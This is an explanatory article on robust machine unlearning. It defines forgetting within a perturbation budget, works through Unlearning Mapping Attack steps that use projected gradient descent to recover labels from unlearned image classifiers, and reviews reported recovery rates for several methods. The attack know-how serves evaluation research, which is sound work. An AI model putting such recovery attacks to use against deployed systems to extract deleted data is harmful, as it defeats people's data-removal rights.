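# Robust unlearning as a formal criterion of forgetting within a perturbation budget

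## What does it mean for a model to forget its training data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data no longer affects its behavior. Robust unlearning also requires that the forgotten output remain unrecoverable after a small change to the input or the model. The demand for unlearning came first from data protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data in certain circumstances, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on those records.

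### A small image classifier

One example of a model is a program that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. Images in CIFAR-10, the standard dataset for this task, are 32 by 32 pixels, so the program receives each one as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. It puts these numbers through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations to produce a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The multipliers are the model's weights, and a typical network for this task has millions of them.

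Training sets the weights. They start at random values, so at first the scores are noise. The loss is a single number for how wrong the scores are on the training images: close to zero when the correct class wins clearly, large when a wrong class does. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against the gradient and repeats this thousands of times, until the loss is low. (The same calculation works on pixels. Hold the weights fixed, and the gradient shows which pixels to change in order to move the output.)

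Deletion is hard because a cat photograph changed nearly all of the model's weights during training, as did thousands of other photographs. An engineer therefore can't remove its influence by blanking out a particular weight.

Suppose the owner of some training photographs asks for their removal. Those photographs are the forget set, and the other training images are the retain set. The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one, the retrained model, from scratch on the retain set alone. Every learning algorithm allows this, as Ginart and colleagues point out, so the only difficulty is the computation, which can take weeks for a large model. Most unlearning methods therefore save computation by starting from the original model, f, which was trained on all the images. The result is the unlearned model, f_u, which researchers usually judge by how closely it resembles the retrained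 model.

### Two aims under one word

Suppose the forget set contains one ordinary photograph of a cat, and the retain set contains thousands of other cat photographs. A model retrained without the one photograph will very probably still label it "cat", because the others were enough to learn from. The retrained model fully meets the aim of removing the photograph's influence, since the photograph never influenced it, but fails if the aim was for the model to no longer recognise the photograph.

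A model retrained without the deleted data often still labels that data correctly. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and retrained. The original model had labelled all of those images correctly, and the retrained model mislabelled only 9.47% of them. In *RUB*, Xuan and Li (2025) deleted individual images instead. Their retrained model labelled 93.78% of the deleted images correctly, close to its 93.34% accuracy on ordinary test images, which it was also not trained on. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise reports that a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set often stays relatively high.

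Some examples do leave a mark of their own. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the case of a cat photograph that carries the label "chair". A model can learn this oddity if the photograph is in its training set, and will not guess it otherwise. They use a memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020:

memorisation of x = Pr[a model trained on D gives x its label] − Pr[a model trained on D without x gives x its label]

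Here D is the full training set, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The mislabelled cat scores near 1 and the ordinary cat near 0. If every example in the forget set scores near 0, the right way to remove their influence is to leave the model unchanged.

An unlearning method can therefore overshoot. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, raising the loss instead of lowering it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hsu and colleagues, it raised the error rate on the forgotten images to 61.37%, compared with 9.47% for the retrained model, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 85.98%, compared with 93.30% after retraining. That might be acceptable if the goal were to make the images unrecognisable, but it is a worse result than retraining if the goal is a model that behaves as if the images had never been in its training data. Further training on the retain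 set alone undershot, with an error rate of zero on the forgotten images.

In the opposite failure, the output disappears but the training data's influence remains. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting the part of the classifier that computes the "cat" score prevents it from ever answering "cat" again but leaves every earlier layer unchanged. The paper also proves that, for any model, one can build a second that gives identical outputs on every input but also contains all the features of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. No score that depends only on outputs can distinguish the two. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information at the output while recoverable traces persist in intermediate layers.

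Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should distinguish the aims, but they use the word "unlearning" for different ones. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, when the forget set contains only samples of it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, and would call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

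Researchers disagree about what removing a concept means, not only about what to call it. Triantafillou and colleagues still use a retrained model as the reference, one trained without any example of the concept, whether or not the example was in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues regard such goals as matters of policy. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and nothing in the training data settles which. The first view works well when the concept has clear boundaries. When Xuan and Li removed an entire CIFAR-10 class, the retrained model labelled none of that class's images correctly, so matching the retrained model also meant removing the concept. The view works less well for broad abilities, as Triantafillou and colleagues concede, because a skill such as detecting edges in images may come from so many examples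 that there is no natural subset to leave out.

The aim of unlearning determines what counts as evidence of success. Yoon and colleagues imagine a language model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems. If its developer trains it to refuse those particular problems, the model will pass a test of refusals, but it may keep the general skill it learned from the solutions. They accept that refusal is often enough when the goal is only to control the model's output, but refusal is not evidence that the data's influence is gone.

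### Exact and approximate unlearning

For the first aim, "as if the model had never seen the data" has a precise form. Training is random, because the starting weights and the order of the images vary, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions over models. Write A for the training procedure, U for the unlearning procedure and S for the forget set, so that D∖S is the retain set. Unlearning is exact if

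U(A(D), S, D) =ᵈ A(D∖S)

where =ᵈ means "has the same probability distribution as". Run both procedures many times, and the two collections of models would be statistically identical. Nobody who received one model could do better than guess which procedure had made it.

Some models can forget data exactly without full retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers that depend on the training data only through stored sums and later choices that can be rechecked, so deletion is mostly subtraction. The result matched retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error. However, this design reduced accuracy, and the classifier reached only 49% on CIFAR-10 with image features designed entirely by hand. It reached 98% with features from a large existing network, but the guarantee then does not cover the data used to train that network.

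Exact unlearning also does not hide that a deletion took place, because an attacker who has the models from before and after can compare them. On small models that had overfitted their data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out the deleted records this way with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For most neural networks exactness is too expensive, and researchers settle for closeness. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted a definition from differential privacy, the theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. A procedure achieves (ε, β)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

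Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ W] + β

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. (Most papers write δ for β.) W can stand for any property a model might have, such as "labels this photograph a cat". Take ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. If half of all retrained models have the property, then between about 45% and 55% of unlearned models have it too. The number ε limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities may stray from one, and β is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. With both at zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

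Guo and colleagues show that unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Consider a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight, and that weight is zero if the example was absent. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.0001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the example was there. Their definition avoids this problem because "that weight is not zero" counts as a property W, and the retrained model never has it.

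### Size, nearness and convexity

To define which inputs are close to a photograph, we need a measure of closeness. A perturbation, δ, is a list of changes to add to an input, here 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. A norm assigns the list a single size. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the size of the largest single change. The ball of radius r around an input x contains every input x + δ for which the size of δ is at most r, and r is the budget. In two dimensions, the Euclidean ball is a disc and the maximum-norm ball is a square. A common budget in image experiments is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means that each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small are hard to notice by eye.

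A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. Balls are convex in every norm. A function g is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which in symbols is

g(λa + (1−λ)b) ≤ λg(a) + (1−λ)g(b) for every λ between 0 and 1.

If a function and the set being searched are both convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum. A search that follows the gradient downhill then behaves much like a marble in a bowl, which settles at the lowest point wherever it is released. Without convexity, the search can behave more like a marble in an egg carton, which settles in the nearest hollow, so where it stops is little evidence of whether a deeper hollow exists elsewhere.

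Some classifiers, such as logistic regression, have a training loss that is convex in the weights. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the input values into a probability, and Guo and colleagues rely on the convexity of its loss. Networks with several layers generally have a loss that is not convex in the weights. Even if a loss is convex in the weights when the images are fixed, it may not be convex in the pixels when the weights are fixed.

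### What ordinary tests leave out

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to verify unlearning and divides them into behavioural checks, which examine a model's responses to inputs, and parametric checks, which examine its weights or quantities derived from them. The usual test is behavioural. In Xuan and Li's version, the tester runs f and f_u on both data sets and requires the average distance between their outputs to exceed a tolerance, t, on the forget set and to stay small on the retain set. This measures distance from the original model, not the retrained one, so it fits the second aim better than the first.

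Both averages use the unaltered images. If a model passes on a forgotten photograph, that does not show that it would pass on a copy with a few pixels slightly brighter. Hsu and colleagues raise the same objection to comparisons with a retrained model, because the two models may agree on a forgotten image and disagree on a barely altered version of it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, extend the concern to the weights, since testing the model in its current state does not show whether the knowledge might return if the weights changed slightly.

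The ordinary test runs the model on only one image in the ball around each forgotten photograph. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the ball holds as many as 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

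## What exactly does robust unlearning require?

Robust unlearning extends the ordinary test from the forgotten photograph to the whole ball of images around it. Xuan and Li proposed the condition in April 2025, in a paper then titled *Verifying Robust Unlearning*. They later renamed it *RUB*, and that version is in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. In the notation used here, the unlearned model f_u must meet two conditions:

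1. d(f_u(x + δ), f(x)) > t for every x in the forget set and every δ of size at most r.
2. The average of d(f_u(x), f(x)) over the retain set is small.

Here d is a distance between two outputs, such as two lists of class probabilities. The first condition covers every x, so one recoverable photograph among thousands makes the model fail. It also covers every δ, so the attacker may tailor the perturbation to each photograph. Only the unlearned model receives the altered image. The target, f(x), is the original model's output on the unaltered image, and it stays fixed while the attacker searches for δ.

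The 2025 version calls this condition a definition. The 2026 version calls it a proposition, although its discussion of the results still refers to "Definition 4". A proposition needs a proof, but this condition only fixes what "robust unlearning" means, so "definition" is the better label.

The numbers r and t mean little without a specified norm for the perturbation and distance for the outputs. For example, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 8/255 in the maximum norm can have a Euclidean size of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, because it can change all 3,072 values at once.

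Xuan and Li's condition covers only changed inputs, but other researchers use "robust" for different things. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) lists robustness to corrupted inputs, to prompts crafted to bring back forgotten knowledge, and to later changes in the weights. It studies a fourth kind, robustness to a poor-quality forget set.

### Budgets for classifiers and generators

When Xuan and Li test classifiers, they limit the perturbation to 8/255 or 16/255 in the maximum norm. They regard these as the largest changes that preserve an image's main features, and they call an unlimited attack meaningless. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the forgotten cat photograph with another from the retain set. Any model that still recognised cats would then return the old answer and fail the test because it had kept a useful ability.

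Image generators are different because their output can itself be the forgotten material. If some input makes the unlearned model reproduce a forgotten photograph, it may not matter how strange that input looks. Xuan and Li therefore allow an unlimited perturbation budget for generators. In their general formula, the unlearned model's input is δ rather than x + δ, so the attacker can use any input.

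If the perturbation budget is unlimited, the input may contain the answer. In one of Xuan and Li's tasks, the model has to fill in the masked part of a picture. The attacker's search compares each result with the original model's output, so information about the missing part can get into the input. A model that only copied its input could then seem to remember the picture. Recovery with a small perturbation is better evidence of memory, and Xuan and Li found that small perturbations were enough.

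A generator's perturbation budget can also be limited. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on generators as a search for the prompt that brings out the forgotten concept most strongly, with a penalty for straying from a starting prompt. The prompt must also look harmless, and the number of queries is capped. The penalty and the harmlessness requirement limit which inputs count, but the query cap limits only the attacker's effort. A model that passes under the cap may therefore still fail Xuan and Li's condition, which covers every allowed input, including those the attacker never tries.

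### The smallest reachable difference

The first condition contains a separate requirement for every perturbation in the ball. One number per photograph can replace them all. The smallest reachable difference is

m(x, r) = min over all δ of size at most r of d(f_u(x + δ), f(x))

If even the smallest distance exceeds t, then every distance does, so the first condition is the same as

m(x, r) > t for every x in the forget set.

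The minimum exists because the ball includes its boundary and a standard network's output changes continuously with its input. But finding the minimum is easy only in special cases, such as convex problems.

Raising r or t makes the condition stricter. A larger ball contains the smaller one and gives the attacker more options, so m(x, r) cannot increase as r grows. A higher t requires m(x, r) to be larger. A model that passes at one pair (r, t) therefore also passes at any pair where neither number is higher. At r = 0, the ball contains only the photograph itself, so m(x, 0) is the distance that the ordinary test measures.

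One can also fix t and find the budget at which the model starts to fail. Let R(x, t) be the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the output to within t of the original. The model passes on x at every budget below R(x, t) and fails at every budget at or above it. It passes on the whole forget set only at budgets below the smallest R(x, t) of any photograph in the set.

Work on ordinary attacks has long used a similar measure. *DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) averages this distance over all inputs. An average would not work for robust unlearning, because a few photographs that are very hard to recover could offset one that is easy to recover.

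Suppose the forget set has three photographs and d is the Euclidean distance between lists of class probabilities, which can be at most about 1.41. These values are invented:

| Forgotten photograph | m(x, 0) | m(x, 8/255) | m(x, 16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Ship | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Truck | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Smallest of the three | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The bottom row determines whether the model passes in each case. With t = 0.5, the model passes at a budget of 8/255 but fails at 16/255, where the ship's output comes within 0.30 of the original, so the largest budget it can pass at that tolerance is between the two. With t = 0.2, it passes at both budgets. With t = 0.8, it fails at 8/255 because the ship's value is exactly 0.8 and must be greater than 0.8 to pass.

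The truck has the lowest value before any attack, but the ship is the easiest to recover at both budgets. Testing only the unaltered photographs would therefore have wrongly identified the truck as the easiest to recover.

### An attacker who wants the right answer

Most research on perturbed inputs assumes an attacker who wants a wrong answer. The model labels a photograph correctly, and the attacker looks for a nearby image that it gets wrong. In a recovery attack the unlearned model no longer gives the old answer, which was usually right, and the attacker wants it back. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, set two such aims side by side. For an image x with true label y, and a nearby image x′ within the budget:

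- an adversarial example has f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y;
- a hypocritical example has f(x) ≠ y and f(x′) = y.

They chose the second name because a "false friend" could use such images to hide a bad model's mistakes from whoever was checking it. They were concerned with quality control, not unlearning, but the search is nearly the same.

A model can resist ordinary attacks but fail against recovery attacks, or the reverse. If it answers "cat" for every image in the ball around a forgotten cat photograph, no ordinary attack within the budget can succeed, but the model has plainly not forgotten the photograph. If it answers "dog" for one image in the ball and "ship" for the next, it is unstable in the ordinary sense, but it may pass as robustly unlearned because it never answers "cat". Recovery still needs to be tested in models trained to resist ordinary attacks. On such models, Tao and colleagues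 found that hypocritical attacks succeeded much more often than attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label.

Recovery attacks and hypocritical attacks aim for different outputs when the original model was wrong. If the original model had learned to answer "chair" for the cat photograph labeled "chair" in the training data, a recovery attack would try to bring back that answer, while a hypocritical attack would try to make the model answer "cat", the true label.

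What the new output is compared with matters in ordinary attacks too. Diochnos and colleagues found that some researchers compare the prediction on the altered input with the model's prediction on the original input, some with the true label of the original input, and some with the true label of the altered input. The three comparisons agree if the model's original prediction was correct and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Without those assumptions, they can give significantly different results, even on very simple learning problems.

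Xuan and Li use a fourth reference, the output of a different model on the unaltered input. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so "cat" is the correct answer. None of the three ordinary definitions would count that answer as a fault in a model that also answers "cat" for the unaltered photograph, but in a recovery attack it is the evidence that unlearning failed. Whether it is also evidence of memory depends on whether a model that had never seen the photograph would give the same answer.

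### Averages and individual photographs

The ordinary test requires the average distance on the forget set to exceed t, while the robust condition applies to each photograph separately. In the table, the average at r = 0 is 1.13, so the model would pass the ordinary test at t = 1. It fails the robust condition at that tolerance even with a budget of zero, because the truck's distance is 0.90. Averaging under attack would be just as misleading. At a budget of 16/255, the average is 0.67, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.5 even though the ship's output has nearly returned to the original.

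A model that passes the robust condition does have an average distance above t on the unaltered photographs, because its distance is above t on each of them.

Two papers give good reasons to prefer the stricter form. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that methods designed to score well on average leave many examples exposed to attacks that target them individually. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that models memorise some examples more than others, so testing on a random forget set tends to understate how much can leak.

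The retain condition is still an average, so it can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose the retain set has 45,000 photographs, and unlearning completely reverses the model's output on 450 of them, a distance of 1.41 each, but leaves the rest unchanged. The average distance is then 0.014, which would look like almost perfect preservation. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that such uneven damage does occur. With common image-unlearning methods, the model's outputs differ most from a retrained model's on examples that the network represents similarly to the forgotten ones. Robust unlearning may damage these examples further, since it requires the output to change throughout a ball and not only at its centre. A limit on the distance for the worst retained photograph, or for the worst one percent, would catch this damage.

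### The choice of the original model as reference

Both conditions compare f_u with the original model, whereas approximate unlearning compares it with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues allow any measure of closeness to the retrained model, as long as it is stated. Xuan and Li write that robust unlearning should also leave a model indistinguishable from a retrained one, but neither condition involves a retrained model.

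The requirements to be close to the retrained model and far from the original can conflict. Suppose the original model gives an ordinary cat photograph a 0.99 probability of being a cat, and a model retrained without that photograph gives it 0.95. If the only two outcomes are "cat" and "not cat", the Euclidean distance between these outputs is 0.057. An unlearned model whose output is within 0.1 of the retrained model's can be at most 0.157 from the original's, by the triangle inequality. It therefore fails the robust condition for any t of 0.157 or more, at every budget, and so does the retrained model itself.

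Hsu and colleagues cite Xuan and Li's definition, which concerns what perturbations do to the unlearned model. They then choose a retrained model as their reference and ask whether perturbations can reveal a difference between it and the unlearned model.

### What the retain condition rules out

Without the retain condition, a useless model could pass, such as a classifier that ignores its input and always gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. If the original model was certain of its answer, the distance between the two outputs is 0.95 whatever the attacker does to the image, so the classifier passes at every budget, including an unlimited one, for any t below 0.95. It fails the retain condition because its outputs are just as far from the original model's on the photographs it was supposed to keep.

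An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing, but its output still depends on the pixels, so an attacker can steer it by changing them. Tao and colleagues tested a simple untrained network that labelled 8.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Perturbations of at most 8/255 raised that to 99.56%. Two larger untrained networks reached 57% and 41%.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in language models, where the attacker retrains the weights instead of changing the input. Earlier work had used the distance between the original and unlearned weights to predict how well a model would resist this attack. In one of the paper's comparisons, that distance was greatest for models that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues had deliberately ruined with noise. They conclude that "a utility-collapsed model is not meaningfully robust".

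A system can meet both conditions without removing anything from the model. For example, a filter in front of the original model could check whether an image lies within r of any forgotten photograph. If it does, the system returns equal probabilities for all ten classes. Otherwise the image goes to the original model. As long as no retained photograph is within r of a forgotten one, the outputs on the retain set are unchanged, and no perturbation within the budget recovers the old output. But the original model is still intact, and a perturbation slightly larger than r would get past the filter. The filter also has to store the photographs that someone asked to have deleted, or enough information to recognise them.

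Passing at a finite budget is therefore never enough if the aim is to remove the photographs' influence.

### Distance, divergence and accuracy

Xuan and Li state the condition as a distance between outputs, but their attack can minimise any measure of difference that suits the task. For classifiers they suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for image reconstruction the mean squared error. For models that generate images from text by removing noise in steps, they compare the two models' noise estimates. They conclude that a model is robust if the smallest value of the chosen measure exceeds the tolerance t, although the same t does not mean the same thing under each measure.

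With two outcomes, if the original model gives "cat" probability p and the unlearned model gives it q, the KL divergence from the original output to the unlearned one is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Euclidean distance is √2 · |p − q|. Suppose p = 0.9, and compare two possible unlearned models:

| Unlearned model's probability of "cat" | Answer | Euclidean distance | KL divergence |
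|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Not cat | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.999999 | Cat | 0.14 | 1.06 |

If the tolerance is a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the first output passes and the second fails. If it is a KL divergence of 1, the first fails and the second passes, even though the second is more confident of "cat" than the original was. The second output's divergence is large because the original gave "not cat" a 10% chance and the second model reduces that to one in a million. Swapping the two distributions in the formula reverses the ranking again, giving 0.75 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. A tolerance in KL divergence therefore needs a stated direction as well as a number.

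By Pinsker's inequality, a Euclidean distance above t between two lists of probabilities implies a KL divergence above t², so a proof of robustness in the Euclidean norm carries over to KL divergence with tolerance t² in place of t. The second row of the table shows why the reverse fails.

Experiments on classifiers usually report a third quantity, accuracy, which is the share of forgotten photographs that the model labels correctly. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. If the original model gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 and the unlearned model gives it 0.49, the label changes although the distance is only 0.03. If the original gave it 0.99 and an attacker raises the unlearned model's probability to 0.51, the label returns although the distance is still 0.68.

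When the original model is certain of the correct label, the two measures can be related more exactly. The old label stops being the top prediction only if another class is at least as probable. The closest such output splits the probability evenly between the two classes, at a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. With ten classes, the most distant output that still has the old label on top is almost uniform, at a distance of nearly √0.9, or about 0.95. The label has therefore returned if the distance is below 0.71 and has not if it is above 0.95, while in between either is possible. To guarantee that no perturbation within the budget brings the label back, t has to be at least 0.95.

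A model can have zero accuracy on a class and still have the features needed to recognise it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained a network on handwritten digits without any examples of the digit 3, and its accuracy on 3s was zero. After they refitted only the last layer, using all ten digits, accuracy on 3s rose to 95%. The earlier layers had learned features from the other nine digits that were also useful for recognising 3s.

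## How is a recovering perturbation searched for, and what has been found?

The ball around a forgotten photograph contains far too many images for an attacker to try them all. Xuan and Li's Unlearning Mapping Attack instead starts near the photograph and uses the gradient to change the pixels step by step, moving the unlearned model's output towards the original model's. If the distance between the two outputs falls to the tolerance or below, the unlearned model has failed the first condition of robust unlearning.

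Hsu and colleagues instead sample perturbations at random, which suits their aim of measuring how often the forgotten label comes back. But a random sample can easily miss a rare perturbation that breaks the condition.

### The steps of the attack

The attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker has the models themselves and can compute gradients through them. The attacker also has the forgotten photographs. For each photograph x, the search runs as follows:

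1. Run the original model on x and store its output, f(x), as the target.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation, δ.
3. Run the unlearned model on x + δ and measure how far its output is from the target.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed.
5. Move every colour value by a fixed step, α, in whichever direction lowers the distance.
6. If any change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the budget.
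7. Repeat from step 3 for a set number of steps.

Steps 4 to 6 fit into one formula:

δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇ d(f_u(x + δ), f(x))))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. The projection Π moves a perturbation outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm, it limits each entry of the perturbation to between −r and r.

The sign step suits the maximum norm because moving all 3,072 colour values by 1/255 uses no more of the budget than moving one of them. For a small enough step, no other change of the same size lowers the distance more.

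This method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label, so their formula has a plus where this one has a minus. The method has since become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

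The attacker uses the original model only in step 1 but needs the unlearned model's weights at every step. If the original model gave its answers probabilities close to 1, an attacker who knew only the old labels could construct almost the same targets.

### Two steps on a two-pixel image

Suppose an image has two grey pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the forgotten photograph is x = (0.50, 0.50). The original model gave it a 0.9 probability of being a cat. The unlearned model computes a score, s = 8x₁ − 12x₂ + 1, and converts it to a probability of being a cat, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The unaltered photograph has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

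In this example, the budget is 0.1 in the maximum norm, the step is 0.06, and the search starts from no perturbation to keep the arithmetic short. The search minimises (0.9 − p)², whose gradient at the start is (−1.99, 2.98), so brightening the first pixel or darkening the second would bring the output closer to the target. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, −1 and +1, so it adds 0.06 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.06 from the second, even though the gradient is larger for the second.

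The next step has the same signs and brings the total change in each pixel to 0.12. The projection cuts this back to the budget of 0.10.

| Stage | Pixels | Probability of "cat" | Euclidean distance from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After step 2, before projection | (0.62, 0.38) | 0.80 | 0.14 |
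| After step 2, after projection | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.73 | 0.24 |

More steps would not help, because each would push both pixels outwards again and the projection would return them to (0.60, 0.40). In this simple model that corner is the best point in the ball, so the smallest reachable difference is 0.24. With a tolerance of 0.4, the model passes the ordinary test, where the difference is 0.89, but fails the robust one. It would pass both if the tolerance were 0.2.

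Xuan and Li's printed algorithm does not project onto the ball. After each step it only clips the values to between 0 and 1, the valid range for a pixel. In the example, that version would reach a distance of 0.14 at the second step and wrongly fail the model at a tolerance of 0.2.

The printed algorithm clips only to the pixel range and doesn't enforce the perturbation budget. That is enough for the image generators, where the budget is unlimited, but the classifier tables give budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. In one test the attack takes 100 steps of 1/255, which could move a colour value by about six times the larger budget if nothing enforced the limit. The classifier results do change with the budget, so the code probably enforces it and the mistake is probably only in the printed algorithm.

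### Removing a whole class

The main experiments on classifiers use ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and three data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Xuan and Li's forget sets were one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet. They compared retraining with five cheaper methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the original model further on the retain set alone.
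- Random labelling trains it on the forgotten images with random labels in place of the true ones.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set, and shifts them accordingly.
- ℓ1-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.
- SalUn also uses random labels, but changes only the weights that matter most to the loss on the forget set.

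The table shows the percentage of forgotten images that each model labelled correctly before and under an attack with a budget of 8/255. Each figure is an average over ten runs of the unlearning method with different random seeds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.55 → 99.96 | 0.48 → 99.28 | 79.01 → 99.99 |
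| Random labelling | 0 → 5.82 | 3.20 → 51.53 | 2.09 → 99.78 |
| Influence unlearning | 8.76 → 99.12 | 53.37 → 99.93 | 94.44 → 99.99 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0 → 98.30 | 1.30 → 99.77 | 45.99 → 99.99 |
| SalUn | 0 → 7.13 | 4.13 → 61.57 | 5.95 → 99.98 |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ1-sparse and SalUn both score zero on the ordinary test, but the attack recovers nearly every label from ℓ1-sparse and about one in fourteen from SalUn. Random labelling and SalUn both train directly on the forgotten images, while fine-tuning and ℓ1-sparse never use them, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-100 and disappears on Tiny-ImageNet. It also shrinks with a larger budget. At 16/255, the attack recovers 26.87% of the labels from SalUn on CIFAR-10 and 85.16% on CIFAR-100.

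Robust unlearning requires every forgotten photograph to resist, so SalUn's 7.13% is a failure, just as 98.30% is. If a returned label counts as recovery, all five methods fail on all three data sets, even at the smaller budget. Only retraining has no recovered labels, at either budget. That is not yet a proof that it passes, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. (When the forget set was a random selection of individual images, the attack recovered nearly all the labels from the retrained model too.)

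In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) suggest one possible reason why such a small change to the pixels brings back a whole class. The last layer of a classifier adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score. Lowering the bias for "aeroplane" makes that answer less likely on every image but leaves the features that identify aeroplanes in place. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that several unlearning methods had made the forgotten class's bias strongly negative.

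Suppose an aeroplane photograph scored 8 for "aeroplane" and 5 for "bird" before unlearning lowered the aeroplane bias by 6. The scores are now 2 and 5, so the attacker has to close a gap of 3 using features that still respond to aeroplanes.

The retrained model may also resist perturbations because its "aeroplane" score is low. "Aeroplane" was never the right answer in its training, so training lowered that score on every image. Its zero result is therefore weak evidence about its features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with handwritten digits that a model retrained without a class can still have features that identify that class.

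Xuan and Li also tested whether the attacked outputs look like outputs on training data. They trained ten more ResNet-50 models on a sample of the images, then used those models' outputs on seen and unseen images to train a detector for each class. For ℓ1-sparse on CIFAR-10, the share of forgotten images that the detectors flagged as training data rose from 0% to 87% at a budget of 8/255.

The detection results add little to the accuracy figures. The attack moves the output towards one that the original model gave for a training image, so a detector that uses only outputs should flag the image whenever the attack works. The paper also reports only the detectors' recall (the share of forgotten images they flagged), and a detector that flagged every image would have perfect recall.

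### Search effort and the two versions of the results

The number of labels recovered depends on the search as well as the model. Xuan and Li varied the settings of the attack on CIFAR-10 models unlearned with SalUn, at a budget of 16/255. With 100 steps, the attack worked best when each step was about 0.7/255 to 1/255. Much smaller steps cannot reach the limit of the budget, because 100 steps of 0.1/255 change a colour value by at most 10/255. A step of 16/255 goes from no perturbation to the limit in one move and can skip over the perturbations that work.

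With the step size fixed at 1/255, searches generally succeeded more often when they ran for more steps, in tests of up to about 190 steps. The recovery rate from a short search may therefore be lower than a longer search would give.

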